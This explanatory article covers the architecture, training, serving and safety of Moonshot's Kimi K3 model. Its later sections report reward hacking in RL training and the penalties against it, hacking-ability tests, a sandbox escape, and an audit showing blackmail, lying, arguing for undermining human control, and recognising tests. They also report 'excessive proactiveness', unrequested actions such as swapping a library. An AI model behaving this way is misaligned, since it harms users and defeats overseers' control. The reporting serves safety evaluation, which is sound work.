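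According to Raschka, the technical report finds that AttnRes lowers prediction error and raises benchmark scores slightly but consistently. It adds about 4% to the cost of training the model and 2% to the cost of running it. He considers it the only change to K3's architecture not made for efficiency. For a model this expensive, 4% of the training cost is a lot of money, so Moonshot must have expected the small improvement to hold at full size.

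### More experts, each with less to read

Adding experts had helped in K2, but every extra expert takes up memory, and using more of them per token increases traffic between chips.

K3 reduces both with a design that Moonshot calls Stable LatentMoE. Before a token goes to the routed experts, the model compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584 by multiplying them by a learned matrix. The 16 chosen experts work on this shorter list. The model then adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores, and expands the result back to 7,168 numbers. The two shared experts use all 7,168 original numbers.

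K3 sends 3,584 numbers to each of 16 experts, or 57,344 in total. K2 sent the same total, with 7,168 numbers going to each of eight experts. K3 can therefore use twice as many experts in each layer without increasing this traffic. Halving the width also roughly halves the size of an expert with the same internal dimensions, so K3's 896 experts take up about as much memory as 448 full-width ones would.

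The router still takes all 7,168 numbers as input, according to SGLang's developers and Tim Rots, a programmer who rebuilt the architecture from the technical report. Codepointer says it uses the compressed list, but the formula in the report calculates the router's scores from the full list.

### Quantile Balancing

Without balancing, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts train on more tokens, improve faster and are then sent even more tokens, while other experts get none and stop learning. Uneven loads also slow the hardware.

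The usual remedy, which DeepSeek-V3 used, adds a number called a bias to each expert's score before the router chooses. After every training step, the biases of overloaded experts go down by a fixed amount and those of underloaded experts go up by the same amount. The fixed amount is hard to choose. If it is 0.001 and a bias needs to fall by 0.2, the correction takes 200 steps, but a much larger amount makes the biases swing back and forth without settling.

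Quantile Balancing calculates how large the correction should be. In this example, three tokens each need one of three experts, A, B and C, so each expert should get one token. Before any correction, all three tokens go to A.

| Token | Scores for A, B, C | Cutoff | Scores with the new biases | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | A |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | B |
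| 3 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | C |

The cutoff for each token is the highest score that misses selection, which here is the second highest. Expert A's scores exceed the cutoffs for tokens 1, 2 and 3 by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. A should keep only one token, so the method takes the second-largest of these margins, 0.2, and gives A a bias of −0.2. A's score is then above the cutoff only for token 1. B's margins are 0, 0 and −0.1, so its bias is 0. C's margins are −0.4, −0.5 and 0, so its bias is +0.4. With these biases, each expert receives exactly one token.

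In K3 the cutoff is the 17th-highest score, and each expert should receive one token in 56. The model applies the new biases to the next batch of text, which has different tokens, so the balance is close but not perfect. To reduce communication, the machines count how many margins fall into each of 1,000 ranges per expert and add up the counts, rather than exchanging millions of separate margins. The biases stay fixed after training ends.

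Even when the work is spread evenly, the router may not send each token to the most useful experts. *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) ran every expert on every token in a much smaller model with the same kind of compression, then compared the router's ranking with how much each expert helped. The two matched only weakly, especially in the middle and later layers. In a 10-billion-parameter model, combining the scores of several routers raised the average on nine benchmarks by 0.6 percentage points. The paper did not test K3, but K3 also uses a single router in each layer and could have the same weakness.

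### Keeping the numbers small

Compressing a token, passing it through an expert and expanding it again takes about four successive multiplications by learned matrices. Nothing limits how large the numbers can grow during these steps, and very large numbers can ruin a training run. K3 therefore rescales the experts' combined output to a standard size before expanding it.

It also changes the calculation inside each expert. Many recent models use a function called SwiGLU, in which an expert computes two lists from its input and multiplies them entry by entry. If two matching entries are both 100, the product is 10,000. Moonshot's replacement, the Sigmoid Tanh Unit (SiTU), first limits each factor with a smooth cap:

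cap(*x*) = *c* × tanh(*x*/*c*)

The constant *c* is 4 for one factor and 25 for the other, so no product can be larger than 100. Small factors barely change, so two factors of 1 give about 0.98 instead of 1. Two factors of 100 give just under 100 instead of 10,000.

The cap also makes it easier to run the experts at low precision, where their inputs and weights are divided into small groups of numbers that share a scale. One extreme number makes the scale large for its whole group, which erases small differences among the other numbers.

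### The 2.5-fold efficiency claim

Moonshot AI reports that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" over K2 by a factor of about 2.5. For both designs, Moonshot fitted a curve showing how the error on text outside the training set falls as training computation rises. Based on these curves, a model built and trained like K3 would reach K2's error with about 40% of the computation needed by one built and trained like K2.

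K3 uses 3.2 times as many active parameters for each token as K2, so it needs roughly three times as much arithmetic to process the same text, leaving aside the savings in attention. Moonshot used the gain to build a larger and better model, so the gain does not imply that K3 cost less to train than K2 or is cheaper to run. The figure also does not mean that K3 is 2.5 times as capable, because prediction error has no fixed relation to success at tasks such as repairing software.

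Moonshot attributes the gain to the new architecture, better training data and changes to the training method together, and the figure of 2.5 does not separate their effects. Better data alone can lower the error considerably, as the K2 experiments with rewritten text suggested. The result also depends on the text Moonshot used to measure the error. If K3's training data resembled that text more closely than K2's did, the curves would overstate the improvement.

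Outsiders can check much of the architecture. Rots's reconstruction has 2.778 trillion parameters, 104.1 billion of them active, which agrees with Moonshot's figures to within about 0.1%. He also confirmed that KDA's fast, chunked method gives the same results as the token-by-token formula, apart from rounding errors in the sixteenth decimal place. The largest model he has trained for these tests has about 20 million parameters, far too few to show whether the design performs as well as Moonshot reports.

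Outside researchers cannot reproduce the efficiency figure without Moonshot's private training data for both models. They could still test how much the architecture contributes to it by training small models on public text, with and without each component. Siems and colleagues have in effect begun to do this for KDA, with favourable results at 1.3 billion parameters.

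## How Kimi K3 was trained and is served

Moonshot trained K3 in two phases. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and images. In post-training, Moonshot taught it to follow instructions, reason at different lengths and work as an agent. The company explains most of its methods in the technical report but discloses much less about the data.

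Moonshot also explains why it built such a large model. Open developers had quickly adopted reinforcement learning and long reasoning, but most of their models still had around one trillion parameters. Moonshot argues that if they all applied similar post-training to models of similar size, their results would converge and the best closed models would pull further ahead, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling.

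### Data and computation

Moonshot described how it collected K3's training data but did not release the data, as Neurohive notes. The amount of data is also unclear. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the abstract of *Kimi K2*, but neither the abstract of K3's report nor codepointer's long account of the report gives a token count for K3. The K3 abstract mentions "refined training and data recipes" but does not specify whether these still include text rewritten by a language model, as K2's did.

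The computation used for K3's pre-training can't be estimated without the token count. The usual formula is 6 × active parameters × tokens, because each active parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model. For K2, this gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. For K3, every trillion tokens takes about 6.2 × 10²³, so K3 would have passed K2's total after about 4.9 trillion tokens, and Moonshot probably used far more than that.

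Before a training run of this size, a developer can train a series of small models, plot their prediction error against the computation each used, and extend the curve to the planned size. Moonshot's 2.5-fold efficiency figure comes from comparing such curves for K2 and K3. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports a 1.25-fold gain from Attention Residuals alone. If that gain held at K3's size and the separate gains multiply, the other changes, including the data, together contributed a factor of about two.

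### From 8,000 tokens to a million

Moonshot lengthened the context window in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, 256,000 and finally one million, according to Rots's reconstruction of the model. Training with short windows takes much less computation, because in the Gated MLA layers a token in a million-token text is compared with 128 times as many earlier tokens, on average, as a token in an 8,000-token text. The model can learn most grammar, facts and programming from short texts, so it makes sense to leave long texts until late in training.

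Most documents are shorter than the window, so Moonshot packed several into each training sequence. Moonshot blocked attention between documents and reset the KDA memory at each boundary so that the model would not learn to look for links between unrelated texts.

Few real documents run to a million tokens, and even in those the next word usually depends on only the last page or two. Moonshot therefore created long training documents, some with images, in which related pieces of information are far apart (*Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, 2026). K3 doesn't use position encodings, so Moonshot didn't have to adjust them each time it lengthened the context window.

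Another model built from the same parts is an example of how a developer might divide training tokens between context lengths. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with Attention Residuals and three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. Its developers trained it on 17.5 trillion tokens with a context window of 8,000 tokens, then on 50 billion at 32,000 and 240 billion at 256,000. The two stages with longer windows used less than 2% of the total. Extending the middle stage hardly improved results on long texts, so the developers put most of the extra training into the last one.

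### Per-Head Muon

Moonshot also changed the optimizer. Muon, which the company had stabilised for K2 with MuonClip, keeps the directions in which an update would change a table of weights but makes them all equally strong, a step called orthogonalisation. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), software usually approximates this step with about five rounds of matrix multiplication. If one table holds the weights for queries, keys and values, the software can first split it into three, because each part does a different job.

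Per-Head Muon takes this splitting further and orthogonalises each attention head's update separately. Suppose a table covers two heads, each with a single row, and the raw updates are (10, 0) and (1, 0). The table as a whole has only one direction, which Muon scales to length one, so the updates become about (0.995, 0) and (0.0995, 0). The second head still changes a tenth as fast as the first. Applied to each head separately, Muon gives (1, 0) for both. Real tables have many directions and the effect is less extreme, but heads with large raw updates can still keep the other heads' updates small.

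Per-Head Muon also reduces computation. The query table in a KDA layer has 12,288 rows (128 for each of 96 heads) and 7,168 columns. Orthogonalising the 96 heads' slices separately takes, in total, less than a fiftieth of the arithmetic needed for the whole table, and different chips can work on different heads. It is unknown how much Per-Head Muon improved the finished model, because the 2.5-fold figure combines it with all the other changes.

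### Spreading the work over many chips

Quantile Balancing evens out the experts' loads from one step to the next, but within a step some experts still receive far more tokens than others. The MoonEP library removes the remaining imbalance by copying busy experts to less busy chips. Moonshot proved that if *E* experts are spread over *R* chips, no chip needs room for more than *E*/*R* copies. With 896 experts on 64 chips, for example, each chip holds 14 experts of its own and at most 14 copies. Rots tested his version on 200 random and very uneven loads, including one that sent everything to the same place, and it balanced them all within this limit.

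Equal loads save memory as well as time. With the conventional method, each chip must reserve space in case every other chip sends all its tokens there. On 64 chips, this method needs 64 times as much space as MoonEP, according to codepointer. When a chip holds several of a token's experts, MoonEP also sends the token to that chip only once.

Training on a million tokens requires splitting a single text across chips, which is harder with KDA than with plain linear attention. In plain linear attention, each chip can add up what its own part of the text contributes to the memory, and the total is the sum of the parts. In KDA, later text also fades and erases what earlier text wrote. But each KDA step only multiplies the old memory by one table and adds another, so a whole stretch of text has the same form:

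*S*(end) = *M* × *S*(start) + *N*

Each chip can compute *M* and *N* for its own stretch before it knows the starting memory. For two stretches, the final memory is *M*₂(*M*₁*S*₀ + *N*₁) + *N*₂. In Rots's test, simply adding the parts gave an error of more than 10%, while the correct method matched a single machine's result apart from rounding.

### The image encoder

K3 reads images through MoonViT-V2, a separate network with 401 million parameters. This network divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, processes them in 27 layers and merges each group of four into one token. An image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels has 6,400 squares and becomes 1,600 tokens, which K3 reads in the same sequence as the text.

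Developers usually start from a pretrained vision encoder, often SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. Moonshot did this for its earlier encoder, MoonViT-3D. For K3, it started MoonViT-V2 from random weights and trained it only through next-token prediction, so the encoder learned whatever helped the language model predict the text around an image.

Moonshot chose this mainly for stability. It tracked the gradient norm during training, which measures how strongly each batch of data pushes on the weights. The encoder that started from SigLIP had persistently higher norms with frequent spikes, which can destabilise a run, according to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* (2026), a set of independent study notes on the technical report. MoonViT-V2 was steadier and did equally well on vision tests.

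This is good evidence that a developer with enough images can do without SigLIP. It is weaker evidence that SigLIP caused the spikes, because genaiassembling reports that MoonViT-V2 also had its own optimizer and data adjustments. A developer with much less data might still benefit from starting with SigLIP.

### Fine-tuning with 4-bit weights

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from examples of good answers. From this stage on, Moonshot also prepared the experts for the 4-bit format it planned to release them in. SemiAnalysis takes this starting point from K3's model card. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* describes this preparation as running through all of training, but the model card is the better source.

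Before the shared scale is applied, an MXFP4 weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. If a developer rounds the weights after training, the errors can add up and make the model's answers worse. In quantization-aware training, the computer keeps a precise copy of each weight, say 2.4, but makes predictions with the rounded value, 2. It then applies each training correction to the precise copy. After enough corrections, the weight may pass 2.5 and round to 3, or other weights may change to make up for the error. The inputs to the experts have 8 bits each.

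Outsiders can train the released 4-bit model further. SGLang's developers used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on for it. In 12 hours, they raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is very low for a model this capable, so they probably limited it to short answers. The result shows that further training works, but not that it improves K3 at full effort.

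### Nine models merged into one

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the higher-scoring attempts. Training one model on everything at once often improves some abilities at the expense of others. Moonshot therefore trained nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort (low, high and max). These nine models are unrelated to the 896 experts in each layer.

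To control effort, Moonshot set a token budget for each problem and gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded it. Training started with the largest budget, and Moonshot gradually lowered it to produce the low-effort models.

The nine models then served as teachers for a single student, the K3 that Moonshot released. All of them were Moonshot's own, so this step is separate from the accusation that the company trained on answers from Claude. In ordinary distillation, a student imitates text that its teacher wrote. It then gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes the same ones. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher for that domain and effort level grades every token:

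reward = ln(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

Moonshot limits the size of this reward so that a single odd token cannot dominate an update. It also treats the reward as a fixed number during the update, so the student can improve only by changing the probabilities of its tokens. In this example, the student is equally likely to choose either of two words.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Reward |
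|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | 50% | 90% | +0.59 |
| "banana" | 50% | 10% | −1.61 |

The average reward is −0.51. Without the limit, the average is never above zero, and is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student gets this feedback on every token, whereas a pass-or-fail test gives it one result for a session that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek had used the same method in V4, with more than ten teachers for different domains. Moonshot added separate teachers for each effort level. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* calls the merger lossless but gives no scores for the nine teachers, so readers can't tell whether the student kept all the teachers' abilities.

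### Tasks, rewards and cheating

Training agents requires more tasks in working computer systems than people can write by hand, so Moonshot generated tasks automatically by combining topics from a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and the links between them. Where possible, software scored the final state of the system instead of the agent's account of its work, for example by checking whether the code passed its tests or whether the right database entry had changed. For work without a clear right answer, Moonshot used another model as the judge.

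Moonshot also varied the harness. It could change the harness's tools, instructions, memory and sub-agents, and could imitate Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses. A model trained in only one harness might learn that harness's particular commands and do worse in others. The variety may help explain why K3 scored about the same in Claude Code as in Kimi Code on Moonshot's in-house programming test.

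Checking the final state does not prevent every kind of cheating, because a program that returns the answers its tests expect will also pass. This is called reward hacking, and Moonshot added penalties for it. In tasks about speeding up GPU kernels, the score depends on correctness and on speed compared with an expert's version. Agents lose points for reusing a saved answer to an earlier input, replaying a recorded series of GPU operations, or calculating less precisely. On web development tasks, a project that fails to build or fakes the required result gets no points.

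These rules can catch only tricks Moonshot already knew about. In its launch test of kernels, for example, most models still took small shortcuts in precision, which Moonshot judged acceptable.

### Sandboxes that can pause

Each agent ran its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it could damage without harming anything else. Moonshot first used containers, which share the core of one operating system, but aggressive agents crashed or froze that core. Moonshot then switched to small virtual machines, each with its own operating system, run by the AgentENV software. It created 51,219,741 of these virtual machines during training and testing.

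A sandbox can be idle for up to about 98% of a session while the model writes its next steps. AgentENV can save a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and restart it in 49, and the sandbox uses no processor time or memory in between. Saving is fast because AgentENV copies only the parts of memory that have changed since the last save. It can also duplicate a finished sandbox, so a judge can run tests on the copy without disturbing the original.

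Some sessions are far longer than others, so pausing also keeps most of the chips from sitting idle while the slowest finish. Once a set share of the sessions has finished, Moonshot pauses the rest, updates the model and resumes the unfinished sessions in the next round. The early part of a resumed session therefore comes from an older version of the model, so Moonshot restrains the updates token by token to limit the effect of the mismatch. A reinforcement-learning experiment with a million-token window needs only a few hundred GPUs, partly because KDA uses little memory.

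### Drafting tokens ahead

Moonshot trained a small draft model that proposes several tokens for K3 to check at once. Moonshot trained the draft model directly to increase the rate at which K3 accepts its proposals, whereas developers usually train a draft model to imitate the large one. The acceptance rate is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the lower of the two models' probabilities. If K3 gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% and the draft model gives each 50%, the rate is 50% + 30% = 80%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this rate, according to the newsletter arxiviq's review of the technical report.

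With a draft model of their own, SGLang's developers raised K3's speed for a single user from about 113 to 423 tokens a second.

KDA makes rejected drafts awkward to undo. A full-attention layer can delete the records of rejected tokens, but KDA has already mixed them into its memory. Saving the memory after each of seven drafted tokens would take about 3 GB per session. A method called ReplaySSM instead saves only the inputs for the drafted tokens and replays the accepted ones from the last good memory. SGLang's developers found that this cut the space needed by a factor of about 32.

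### Why KDA complicates prompt caching

Long agent sessions require much less computation when most of their input comes from the cache. In a typical case from the technical report, a programming request contains 400,000 tokens from earlier steps and 4,000 new ones. With a cache, the server processes only the new tokens.

Full attention suits caching. It keeps a separate record for every token, so if two requests share their first 10,000 tokens, the server can reuse those records. KDA keeps one memory and overwrites it with every token. To resume after token 10,000, the server needs a copy of the memory as it was at that point. A copy covering all 69 KDA layers takes at least as much space as the Gated MLA records of about 8,400 tokens, so saving one at every token is impractical.

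Servers therefore used to store the memory in large blocks, often covering several thousand tokens, and could reuse a text only up to the end of a block, so two requests that shared nearly all their text could still miss the cache. vLLM (2026) describes a new approach that lets texts match partway through a block. In its example, a block covers 6,144 tokens, and texts can match at every 512. The server finds the longest match and resumes from the last point within it that has a saved KDA memory. It copies that memory before continuing, so other requests can still use the original.

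vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, where an agent's next request usually continues. For a million-token session, the regular copies alone take about 14 GB, roughly half as much as the 29 GB for the Gated MLA records. This is why SemiAnalysis warns that KDA's memory is not really constant in a working service.

Moonshot also sends each session back to the group of machines that holds its cache, since moving the request takes far fewer resources than moving the saved data. It limits how much capacity very long requests can use at once, because they can need about a thousand times as many resources as short ones.

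Moonshot contributed its caching code to vLLM, where it also helps other models with this kind of attention. The vLLM team had asked Moonshot to announce K3 before releasing the weights, so that the team would have time to test such changes on the final version. This explains at least part of the eleven-day gap between the announcement and the release.

### What outsiders cannot rebuild

The published software is not enough to repeat the training. FlashKDA includes the forward calculation for reading text but not the backward calculation used to correct the weights during training. AgentENV runs the sandboxes but has no code for reinforcement learning.

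Rots also had to choose values for nine settings missing from the report's main table of dimensions. He has implemented and tested many of the report's methods separately, but has not combined them into a system that could train a large model.

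## Safety testing and the risks of releasing the weights

Moonshot reported no safety tests in its K3 launch post. The abstract of its technical report lists results in coding, agent work, knowledge, reasoning and vision but does not mention safety.

American developers usually publish a system card with each major model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. The card typically reports how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how often it deceives users or ignores instructions in tests, and what the developer did about the results. Outsiders have since supplied some of this information for K3, with the most detail on cyberattacks.

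### Tests of K3's hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One of their two tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model starts from a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

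| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws turned into full attacks | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was clearly behind the best closed models, but a low success rate gives limited protection because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

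The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. An ordinary customer with bad intentions could therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

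These results are preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached similar conclusions. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, ran the downloaded model itself. K3 solved several self-contained technical tasks and became the first open-weight model to complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. The first publicly evaluated models to do so were closed models in early 2026, only a few months before K3. On FrontierCyber, which involves looking for unknown flaws in real software, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

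Irregular thinks K3 lags mainly because it is less reliable over long operations, and less because it lacks security knowledge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested another reason. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as its accusers say, K3 could not have learned from answers that Claude's safeguards blocked. The test scores cannot confirm this, because a generally weaker model would also fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks.

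In August the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped a test environment. Frontier ran the test itself with free software from UK AISI, and K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### Misbehaviour, refusals and dangerous knowledge

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), the broadest public audit of K3's behaviour, is one person's work. It tested the model in two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter screening requests. The other used the released weights, hosted by Together, with reasoning off and no filter.

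| Test | Moonshot's service | Released weights at Together |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmails someone in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Stays honest when given a reason to lie | 94% | 51% |
| Argues for undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Argues for something plainly harmful | 0% | 58% |

The differences are large, but the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so the audit cannot show which of them mattered. Moonshot does not offer K3 with reasoning switched off, so the model may also behave unusually when run that way. Other models varied just as widely on the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used blackmail, while GPT-4o did in 13% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98%.

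Agarwal read 100 of K3's responses from Moonshot's service, and all of them stated that the scenario was a test. Of these, 42 gave the test's published name, "agentic misalignment", and 53 named Anthropic, whose researchers devised it. K3's training data presumably included descriptions of the test, so the 4% figure is poor evidence of what K3 would do in an unfamiliar situation. In the set-up without a filter, K3 recognised the blackmail test in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter.

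Without a filter, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The weights therefore retain some safety training. On Moonshot's service, the filter returned blank answers to most of the harmless requests as well. These percentages are approximate because the audit's appendix and main text give different refusal figures.

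K3 also did well against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. It scored 0.048 on a scale where lower is safer, close to GPT-4o's 0.053. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, used K3 as a comparison. K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for staying safe over several turns of conversation, slightly above K2-Horizon's 0.970.

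All of Agarwal's tests used a single exchange and no tools. They are informative about K3 as a chatbot, but much less so about K3 as an agent working for hours with a terminal, which is what Moonshot designed it for.

Agarwal tested K3's dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of facts relevant to weapons. K3 answered 88.9% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's open-weight model, reports chemistry scores of 77% for K3 and 77.5% for GLM-5.2. At least on this test, K3 therefore added little to the dangerous knowledge already available from open models.

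Testing whether a model knows the facts is also different from testing whether it can help someone build a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes two methods that test this more directly. Specialists can try to get dangerous help from the model, or researchers can run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Beam's developer included an uplift trial in its assessment of biological weapons. Agarwal did neither for K3.

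In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, K2 Thinking, for political censorship and measured rates of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Those rates may not apply to K3, and CAISI's joint evaluation with UK AISI covered only cyberattacks, not censorship.

### Weaknesses that Moonshot acknowledges

In the launch post, Moonshot AI warns users about "excessive proactiveness". When K3 runs into a minor problem or an unclear instruction, it may make a decision the user did not expect instead of stopping to ask. For example, someone who asks it to fix one failing test might find that it has also replaced a library the project depends on.

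Moonshot blames the model's unwanted actions on training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. This makes sense, because an agent rewarded for the final state of a system gains nothing by pausing to ask a question. The company advises users to write explicit limits into the system prompt (the standing instructions for a session) or into AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents in a software project. These instructions make unwanted actions less likely, but limits built into the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, give firmer protection. A harness can withhold a password or require approval before files are deleted, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

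The other weakness is that K3 may perform poorly when its earlier reasoning is missing. Moonshot trained K3 on sessions in which all of it stayed in the context window. Some harnesses delete old reasoning to save space, and K3 then has to continue from a kind of session it rarely or never saw in training. Moonshot says K3's output quality may become "highly unstable". The same can happen when a user switches to K3 partway through a session with another model. Moonshot recommends using a harness it has checked, such as Kimi Code, and starting a new session when switching to K3.

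Moonshot gives no figures for how often either problem occurs. The second also complicates outside testing. If an evaluator's harness drops the reasoning, the evaluator may mistake a setup fault for a weakness or safety problem in the model.

### The case for and against releasing the weights

The main objection to releasing the weights of a model like K3 is that nobody can undo the release. If Moonshot discovers that criminals are using K3, it can close their accounts on its own service but cannot stop them from running downloaded copies. Those copies also lack most of the safeguards a developer adds when it hosts a model itself, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out. They keep the refusals trained into the weights, but further training can weaken or remove these.

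Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI had found the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity narrowed during 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also discussed what K3 means for safety policies that depend on control. If an open model can do the same things a few months later, restricting access to a closed one mainly delays the spread of those capabilities, which gives defenders time to repair their software.

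A developer can answer that its model adds little to what is already available. Beam's developer reasoned this way, concluding that the model's contribution to biological weapons was immaterial compared with existing open models. Moonshot could make a similar case for K3 on WMDP, but not on hacking, where K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. If many developers reason this way, each release raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single developer has to justify.

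According to genaiassembling, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter on 24 July in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Some of the signatories would gain commercially from open models, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run them.

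Releasing K3's weights has benefited research. Irregular could run the model on its own machines, and Agarwal could compare the weights with Moonshot's filtered service. Nobody can cut off a researcher who has a copy of the weights, whereas OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use after he sent it questions and answers from his tests of dangerous knowledge.

Releasing the weights also helps defenders. A company can use K3 to look for security holes in its own software without showing the code to anyone else. It can also avoid safeguards like those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were triggered by some tasks in Moonshot's in-house programming test. Customers also become less dependent on a few American companies, one of which, Anthropic, has already suspended its best model once.

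K3's size somewhat limits misuse. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that the model mainly suits well-equipped organisations, although some developers report running it on clusters of consumer graphics cards. The cost of the hardware will stop most individuals from running it themselves, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Others can rent the hardware or use a hosting company, which could notice misuse.

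The evidence from July suggests that releasing K3's weights was much less dangerous than releasing those of the strongest closed models would have been. But tests at release only measure what a model can do with the harnesses available at the time, and better harnesses and further training can make it more capable later.

### The limits on K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was more cautious with K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company planned to release the weights by 4 November.

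Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. It did this partly by removing hacking data from the training material, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it unusual for a launch post to describe so frankly how the company had measured and reduced the model's skill at writing working exploits. He also noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were released.

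Leaving data out of training should be a more lasting safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the skill. Adding a skill the model never learned requires new training, which takes suitable data, expertise and a lot of hardware. But K3.1 Pro probably retains anything its base model had learned about security, since Maier describes it as built on the same base as K3, with most of the changes in later training. Writing exploits also draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A determined group could therefore train much of the missing skill back in, starting with a model that is better at programming than K3.

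The cut also hinders defenders, who often write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. It cannot make the public safer than it was in July, because the original K3 is still available without the cut. At best, it keeps K3.1 Pro from giving attackers much more than they already had.

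## The accusation that Moonshot copied from Claude

Six days after Moonshot launched K3, the White House accused the company of using Claude to build it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. He said Moonshot ran an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between methods of accessing them to avoid detection. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable 5's outputs to make K3.

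Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's answers, which does not require access to Anthropic's weights or code. Some headlines, such as Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026), could suggest that Moonshot had taken the model itself.

In the same post, Kratsios made a second accusation, though it has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied from Claude. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies. Moonshot did not say in its launch post which chips it used to train K3.

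### How unauthorised distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is unauthorised when a company uses someone else's model against the owner's terms.

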